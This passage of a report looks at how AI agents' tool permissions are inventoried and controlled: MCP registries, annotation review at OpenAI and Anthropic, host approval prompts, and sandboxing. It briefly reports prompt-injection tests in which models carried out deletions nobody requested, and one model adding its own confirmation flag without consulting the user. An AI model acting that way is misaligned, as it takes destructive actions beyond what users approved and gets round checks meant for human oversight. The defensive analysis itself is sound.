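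D − P = {search the web with search_web}

Listing a tool whose key has expired is an overclaim. The owner can renew the key or take the tool off the list. Renewing it adds a source of text written by strangers, so the owner should first recheck the combination of tools in the session. Even with the key expired, the assistant can still download web pages with a shell command.

P − U = {send mail without send_email, delete customer records, delete files, run any other shell command}

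These powers may be unnecessary. The first two are both undeclared and unused, so the decision to remove them is easy. The owner should ask the employee before removing any of the others, since a tool that deletes files may be useful in a yearly clear-out. In three months the shell has only converted documents, which a small conversion tool could do instead, and the owner should make that change first. Removing delete_file achieves little while run_shell can delete the same files, and without the shell no remaining tool would use the mailbox token to bypass send_email.

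Unused permissions are normal in computing. Besides the cloud accounts that used 1% of their permissions, Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs for software projects), which found that 99.8% had more privileges than they needed. A long P − U list therefore doesn't show that an agent is unusual or compromised, but an attacker who takes control of the agent can use everything on the list.

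### Granting permissions for one task at a time

Issuing permissions for each task and withdrawing them afterwards also shrinks P − U. Noyan's design, which covers 15 permissions at a fictional company, grants a permission only if three conditions are met: the employee's department is entitled to it, a classifier predicts from the task description that the task needs it, and no rule forbids the resulting combination of permissions.

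Noyan tested the design in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*. A small language model learned from 500 invented office tasks and then predicted the permissions for 100 others. To measure exposure, Noyan gave each high-risk permission a weight of 3, each medium-risk one 2 and each low-risk one 1. An agent with all 15 permissions scores 31.

| Method | Average exposure left | Exposure removed |
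|---|---|---|
| Every permission for every task | 31 | 0% |
| Department limits | 22.35 | 27.9% |
| Department limits and task classifier | 4.85 | 84.4% |

The reduction is large, but it includes permissions that tasks needed, and a system that refused every permission would achieve a 100% reduction. With the limits and the classifier together, 23% of tasks lost at least one necessary permission. Noyan had decided in advance that a usable system should withhold necessary permissions on fewer than 10% of tasks and have a precision of at least 0.90, and no version met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, withheld necessary permissions on only 11% of tasks at the standard settings, but it granted more unneeded permissions.

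The ban on dangerous combinations added nothing while the classifier was working. With the classifier switched off, the ban reduced the exposure of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but it also blocked 6% to 31% of their legitimate tasks. Nearly all of the blocked tasks needed only one permission from a banned pair, but the department held both and the rule removed the one the task needed. Noyan concludes that software should enforce such bans while the agent runs, when it can detect whether the agent tries to use both permissions.

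Many of the remaining errors involved permissions that were too broad. A quarter of the unneeded grants were permissions to read databases. For the office assistant, splitting query_customers into one tool that returns contract dates and another that returns payment details would probably help more than a better classifier.

Comparing tasks with permissions can also reveal limits that are too tight. While building the dataset, Noyan found 46 cases in which a plausible task required something the department's limits didn't allow. Engineers, for example, received outside email but had no permission to read it. Revising the limits and the company's policy reduced these cases to three. Before tightening the assistant's permissions, an owner could collect a few dozen real requests and check that each would still work.

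For now, task-by-task permissions seem best suited to an observe-only trial, or to work where an employee can quickly approve a missing permission. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends judging such systems by their false refusals and the burden they place on users, as well as by the attacks they prevent. By that standard, a system that interrupts nearly one task in four is not ready to run unattended.

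### Checking again after a change

An inventory describes one version of the agent, and the agent's parts can change independently. The two fixes to Anthropic's Git server show why the owner needs more than one kind of check. The first removed git_init, which anyone comparing the old and new tool lists would notice. The second changed how git_add handles paths. A change like that, whether a fix or something harmful, can leave the tool's definition the same, and then only reading the code or repeating the probe would reveal it.

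What the owner needs to repeat depends on what changed:

- After a server update, compare the definitions, read the changed code and repeat the probes.
- After a change to a token, role or shared folder, read the grants again and repeat the probes that depend on them.
- After adding a tool, work out the whole union again, because the new tool may reach credentials that belong to the others.
- After switching to a new model, repeat the behavioural tests and watch the logs. The model has no effect on P, but it may use permissions that the old one left alone.

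Remote servers also need scheduled checks, since their operators can change the code without telling anyone. A program can compare the definitions every day with almost no effort. Probes take more work to set up, but the owner can reuse the invented customers, test mailbox and planted passwords, and run the same probes automatically before each update goes live.

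## Who verifies risk labels, and do agent applications act on them?

Few owners will read the code or run probes for every server they connect. Most will choose servers from a registry or app directory and hope someone there has checked them. The amount of checking varies a lot between the official MCP registry, OpenAI's plugin directory and Anthropic's connector directory.

### The official registry checks names

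The official registry stores only a record of each server. According to Model Context Protocol, the record gives the server's name, where to find it, how to launch it and a description. To publish a record, a developer must prove control of the GitHub account or web domain that appears in the server's name. Glama's *Official MCP Registry Server.json Requirements* (2026), a copy of the official publishing rules, has headings on names, package ownership, permitted package sources and metadata, but none on annotations.

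The MCP Registry leaves security scanning to package registries such as npm and to the marketplaces that copy its records. Its moderation policy warns users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work, but they keep buggy servers and servers with security vulnerabilities. The policy comes closest to requiring accuracy in its definition of spam, which includes servers whose descriptions are stuffed with marketing copy and unrelated to their code. The rule against broken servers is largely unenforced, given that Trofimov and Novikov failed to reach 48% of the remote servers they contacted.

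The registry's maintainers intend it for marketplaces and tell host applications not to use it directly. This division of labour is reasonable if the marketplaces do the checking. But an owner who finds a server in the registry learns very little beyond who published it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

OpenAI's plugin directory serves both ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, and a plugin may include a remote MCP server. Under OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, a developer verifies their identity, submits the address of a working server, and supplies test prompts with the expected responses. If the server needs a login, the reviewers must be able to use a demo account. OpenAI's software then imports the tool definitions, including the annotations, and the developer explains in writing why each annotation's value fits the tool's behaviour. The explanation can't override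 the annotation. If the server sets readOnlyHint to false but the developer calls the tool "functionally read-only", the developer has to correct the server and scan it again.

According to OpenAI's plugin guidelines, incorrect or missing labels are a common cause of rejection. *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes one such rejection, which said that some annotations did not appear to match the tools' behaviour and asked for an explicit true or false on every tool. So reviewers sometimes compare labels with behaviour, but OpenAI says only that it "may" run automated scans or manual reviews. A listing therefore doesn't prove that a person has tried each tool.

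After publication, OpenAI periodically fetches the server's tool list and compares it with the published one. A new tool stays unavailable until it passes automated checks, and a changed tool keeps its old definition until the new one passes. However, every call goes to the developer's live server. OpenAI keeps a copy of the definitions but not the code, and developers can change the code without another review as long as the published definitions still hold. A change like the one to git_add, which altered how the tool handled paths, could therefore reach users without any reviewer seeing it.

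Anthropic requires every tool to have a title and either readOnlyHint, if it only reads data, or destructiveHint, if it modifies or deletes data. Its submission portal flags tools that lack them. Anthropic's *What is MCP?* attributes 30% of rejections to missing annotations, although that figure may apply to an earlier version of the process.

Anthropic also rejects connectors that transfer money and any tool that accepts both read and write requests to a web service, however carefully the description separates them. The developer has to split such a tool into a read-only tool and one or more tools that write. Splitting the tool is probably more useful than adding another label, because the label on a mixed tool has to cover its worst case. In the office assistant, query_customers would similarly become one tool for looking up customers and another for changing their records.

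By default, software scans each submitted connector, and Anthropic then lists it as "Community", relying on the developer's confirmation that they have run every tool. Some connectors later get a "Verified" review, in which reviewers run a functional test of every tool. Anthropic chooses connectors for this review based on their usefulness to Claude's users, so a dangerous but obscure connector may never get one. A functional test shows that a tool does its job but may not reveal what else it does.

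| | Official MCP registry | OpenAI's plugin directory | Anthropic's connector directory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required annotations | None | readOnlyHint, destructiveHint and openWorldHint | A title, and readOnlyHint or destructiveHint |
| What the operator checks | Who owns the name | Identity and tool definitions, with repeated scans and possible manual review | Policy compliance, by automatic scan; each tool's function, for Verified connectors |
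| What it leaves to others | Security scanning and accuracy | Changes to the server's code | Testing the tools of Community connectors |

MCP and OpenAI can also define the same label differently. Under MCP's definition, a developer can honestly mark send_email as not destructive, but OpenAI tells developers to set destructiveHint to true for any message that the sender can't undo. OpenAI also tells them to set openWorldHint to false for a tool limited to a private account, even if the account is hosted elsewhere. By that rule read_email is arguably closed-world, although anyone can send mail to the mailbox. A host that used the hint to decide which output might contain a stranger's instructions would then trust the employee's email.

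Shi and colleagues urge registries to compare a server's descriptions with its code before listing it. A registry could do this today for packages with public source code, using a program like DCIChecker, but not for a remote server supplied only as a web address. No registry can check the credential that a customer will later connect.

### A signature shows who made a claim

An agent card may carry a digital signature, which the publisher computes from the card's text with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify that this publisher signed the card and that nobody has altered it since. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the A2A specification makes signing optional and advises clients to verify any signatures present.

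The signature doesn't show whether the card is accurate. If the office assistant's vendor signs a card that lists "customer correspondence" but leaves out the shell, the signature will still verify, both on that card and on every copy. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) therefore treats a card's origin and the trustworthiness of its text as separate properties. The registry's check on names doesn't show whether the card is accurate either.

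Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also looked for cards in use. They probed 36.1 million web domains and found 310 valid cards. Two people independently labelled each card by its text. They agreed on 96.8% of the cards (kappa 0.80), and all ten disagreements were over whether a card was benign or suspicious. After discussion, they classed 282 as benign, 27 as suspicious and 1 as malicious. The 9% classed as suspicious or malicious is a minimum for cards with problems, because the annotators never tested the agents and a plausible lie would have passed as benign.

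### The precedent of phone apps

App stores have dealt with self-reported capabilities for much longer. Early Android apps listed the permissions they requested in a manifest, and users had to accept the whole list to install the app. In *Android Permissions Demystified*, Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011) compared the permissions that 940 apps requested with those their code could use. About a third of the apps requested more than they needed. The researchers found signs that developers were trying to request the minimum and made mistakes partly because Android's documentation was poor.

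The errors were more often unneeded permissions than missing ones because Android enforced the manifest. An app would fail if it lacked a permission it needed but still worked if it had extra ones.

Users were a weak check on excess permissions. In *Android Permissions: User Attention, Comprehension, and Behavior* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users and watched 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to permissions when installing an app. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

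Privacy labels are a closer match for MCP's hints, because developers write them and the phone does not enforce them. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2022) examined 1,759 iPhone apps after Apple introduced such labels. About a fifth declared that they collected no data. Of those, roughly 80% contained at least one tracking library, and more than two-thirds contacted a known tracking company's domain when first opened. Some of these labels may still have been correct, since a library can be inactive and Apple exempts some kinds of collection. Mozilla's *See No Evil* (2023) compared the labels of 40 popular Android apps with their privacy policies and found discrepancies in nearly 80%. This comparison only tests whether two statements by the same developer agree, and both could be wrong.

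These audits suggest that unenforced labels will often be wrong, even in a store run by a large company. Their error rates don't apply to MCP, because a hint is a much simpler claim than an account of all the data an app collects.

The comparison also makes agents look safer than they are. A false privacy label misleads the person who reads it but doesn't change what the app does, whereas a model uses a tool's description to choose whether to call the tool and with what arguments. If the description of delete_file says "tidies a folder", the model may delete files when asked to tidy up. In an ordinary app, a programmer has also fixed in advance when each function runs, and a reviewer can find those places in the code. In an agent, the model makes that choice afresh in each session. A phone's operating system also controls every app's access to the user's contacts, but MCP doesn't force a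 host to control a model's access to tools.

### How many applications ask a person

If labels are unreliable, the remaining safeguard is a host application that requests the user's approval before it acts. In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) looked for this approval step in 1,723 host applications on GitHub. They ran 46 searches, discarded projects with fewer than ten stars, and used a language model to identify the applications that connect to MCP servers. A second model then classified each application's controls based on up to 20 relevant files.

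| Control | Applications that have it |
|---|---|
| Logs of MCP activity | 90.8% |
| A list of enabled servers or tools | 77.2% |
| A step that blocks a tool call until the user approves it | 37.2% |
| Neither an enabled list nor an approval step | 20.0% |

The classifications seem sound. They matched the researchers' own labels 98.3% of the time on the 50 applications used to design the categories, and 96.5% of the time on 30 others. The 37.2% figure may overstate how often users are asked for approval, because it counts any application whose code contains an approval step, whether or not every user gets it. It may also make the lack of approval steps look more serious than it is, because about 31% of the sample consisted of developers' testing tools and infrastructure that manages servers, where a prompt may be less useful.

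The most common combination, found in 40% of applications, is a log and a list of enabled tools without an approval step. The owner of such an application decides once whether to enable send_email and does not approve individual messages.

### Servers and hosts each leave it to the other

Yao and colleagues (November 2026) studied both MCP servers and hosts. A server can itself request confirmation through an MCP feature called elicitation, by sending a question to the host, which shows it to the user. This works only if the host supports elicitation, and MCP does not specify what the server should do if the host does not.

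They sampled servers from the 17,554 public projects in the official registry that were written in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript and were neither archived nor copies. They took the 200 with the most stars and 800 others at random. A rule-based extractor found 16,711 tools in these 1,000 repositories and flagged those that might be destructive. The study's definition of destructive includes sending messages, moving money and running arbitrary commands. Language models then labelled 366 of the flagged tools from their code, 269 of them as destructive.

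The extractor turned out to be a poor guide to what was there. When two models listed every tool in 40 of the repositories, they found 319 destructive tools, of which the extractor had flagged 54. It had missed the other 83%, about half because it never found the tool and half because nothing in the tool's name, description or annotations looked dangerous. Yao and colleagues added the missed tools to their estimates, with this result:

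| What the server does before a destructive action | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and the tool has no destructive label | 70% |
| Nothing, but the tool has a destructive label | 20% |
| Requires a confirmation that the model can supply itself | 8.9% |
| Asks the user if the host can relay the question, and otherwise goes ahead | 0.2% |
| Refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

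An estimated 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation (95% confidence interval: 82% to 95%). The split between the first two rows is much less certain because it depends heavily on a few repositories. The labels look good enough for this purpose. Two people who checked 60 tools chose the same confirmation tier as the models for 58 of them. The models labeled some reversible actions as destructive, and correcting this would remove about 12% of the destructive tools.

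The safeguard in the third row offers little protection. A typical tool of this kind deletes nothing until the call includes "confirm=true", which the model can add itself. In 135 of 160 test runs where a user had asked for a deletion, one model included the confirmation in its first call, before the server had requested it and without consulting the user.

Yao and colleagues studied 41 popular open-source hosts: 25 applications and 16 software kits for building agents. An AI coding agent traced what happens to an ordinary tool call in a fresh installation of each. A second agent repeated the work for 20 of them and reached the same result every time. Results from tests on seven running hosts also matched the traces on approval.

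Of the 41 hosts, 32 have no approval step by default. These are all 16 kits and 16 of the 25 applications, including Cline, LibreChat and n8n. Seven other hosts, including Visual Studio Code and Zed, prompt before ordinary calls. A destructive hint changes nothing in these 39 hosts, because they either never prompt or prompt anyway. Only Codex's command-line version uses the hint to decide whether to prompt. In the remaining host, Qwen Code, a language model decides. Visual Studio Code does act on the read-only hint, skipping the prompt for tools that carry it.

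This helps explain why nobody has worked very hard to make destructiveHint accurate. Kit makers leave approval to application developers, and 12 of the 16 kits offer an option or a hook for adding it. Some server developers assume that the host will ask for approval. According to its instructions, one server that controls mapping software skips its own confirmation because hosts "gate destructive tool calls themselves". If connected to LibreChat, a server like that would carry out deletions without anyone's approval. When Yao and colleagues planted instructions in a tool's output, most of the low-cost models they tested carried out deletions that the user had not requested.

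### What would change if hosts prompted

Yao and colleagues paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each host and checked whether a person would have to approve the call under default settings. No approval was needed in 60.7% of pairs with the 25 applications, or in 74.9% of pairs with all 41 hosts.

These figures depend mostly on which applications are in the sample. Servers affect them so little that the share of unapproved pairs, 60.7%, is close to the share of applications without an approval step, 64%. Adding seven closed-source applications, such as Claude Desktop and Cursor, lowers the share of unapproved pairs to 47.5%. Each application also counts equally, however many people use it, so 60.7% is not the share of destructive calls that run without approval.

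The study then recalculates the results for the 25 applications under three changes. The last column covers tools that the extractor flagged but proved not to be destructive.

| Change | Destructive pairs that run unapproved | Destructive pairs that the server refuses | Harmless flagged pairs that cause a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays servers' questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
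| Every host prompts unless the tool is labelled read-only or non-destructive | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses unless a person has answered | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Having hosts relay servers' confirmation requests to users achieves little because so few servers send any. Making servers reject calls they can't confirm with the user would be safe but nearly useless, since most hosts can't relay the request. It would also block calls the user had just approved in the host, because the server doesn't receive that approval. Yao and colleagues suggest letting a host declare that it obtains approval, so that servers would reject calls only when nobody had asked the user. Someone would then have to verify the host's declaration too.

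Prompting by default has by far the largest effect, and it amounts to following MCP's existing rule that an unlabelled tool counts as destructive. The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools labelled as safe. That figure covers only tools that the extractor flagged, and including the ones it missed raises it to at least 10.6% across all hosts.

It could also rise once hosts adopted the rule. Today a developer gains almost nothing by setting destructiveHint to false, because almost no host uses it. If a false value removed a prompt that annoyed users, some developers would set it carelessly or dishonestly, and the estimate assumes that none do. Hosts can rely on labels more safely if a directory has checked them, so label checking and host use of labels need to improve together. A host could also skip prompts only for tools marked read-only. Users would see more prompts, but the host would also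 prompt for destructive tools wrongly marked non-destructive.

### Approval fatigue and sandboxes

Approvals help only if people read the prompts. In Anthropic's experiment, the share of planted dangerous commands that testers blocked fell from about 17% to about 5% as prompts accumulated. The new rule would increase the share of pairings of a destructive tool with an application in which a person gets a prompt from about 35% to about 94%.

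- If people are fresh now and tired afterwards, they block 35% × 17% ≈ 6% of dangerous calls now and 94% × 5% ≈ 5% afterwards.
- If they are already tired now, they block 35% × 5% ≈ 2% now and the same 5% afterwards.

The second case is probably more accurate, because most of today's prompts come from hosts that already ask about nearly every call. More prompting would then help, but much less than one would expect from a fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. The estimate treats pairs as calls and takes its rates from one company's test of coding commands, so only the general pattern deserves much weight.

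People heed some warnings much more than others. For *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt recorded more than 25 million browser warnings. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, but 70% of Chrome's warnings about a site's security certificate. Certificate warnings were often false alarms, which may well be part of the reason, though the two browsers' designs also differed. This is an argument for keeping an agent's prompts rare and specific. Users may consider their answer if the host asks only before send_email contacts a new address, but they probably won't if it also asks before every web search.

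Sandboxing reduces how often users have to approve an agent's actions. According to the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol, developers of autonomous agents tend to regard confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxing instead, while large companies want more annotations than now exist. Visual Studio Code drops the confirmation prompt for servers that run in a sandbox. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that sandboxing had cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84% in internal use. That figure does not show how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped.

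Whether to sandbox a tool or prompt for approval depends on where the tool's effects occur. A sandbox suits run_shell and delete_file because it can limit them to a folder the owner has backed up. It can't do much about send_email, which is meant to reach someone outside. For the office assistant, the owner could confine the shell, make the database account read-only, and require approval only for outgoing mail. The employee would then see a few prompts a day, each with a recipient and message they can judge.

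### Do any official rules require a verified inventory?

As of late 2026, none of the best-known general AI rules appears to require an independently verified list of an agent's tools, although industry-specific rules may.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest. For high-risk systems, its Annex IV requires technical documentation that describes, where applicable, how the system interacts with outside hardware and software, including other AI systems. For an agent, a complete description would have to include its tools. But these requirements do not apply yet, an ordinary office assistant would probably not count as high-risk, and providers assess their own compliance for most kinds of high-risk system.

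In the United States, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) recommends that organisations keep an inventory of their AI systems. The framework is voluntary, and the inventory lists whole systems, so the office assistant would be one entry whether or not it had access to a shell. Federal agencies must publish yearly inventories of how they use AI, but these don't list tools or permissions either.

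The directories' terms are more specific than any of these. Anthropic's policy requires developers to provide all applicable annotations, and OpenAI can remove a plugin whose labels are wrong. Both apply only to developers who want a listing. A company that installs a server from elsewhere or builds its own gets a checked inventory only if it checks the inventory itself or requires a checked one in its vendor contract.
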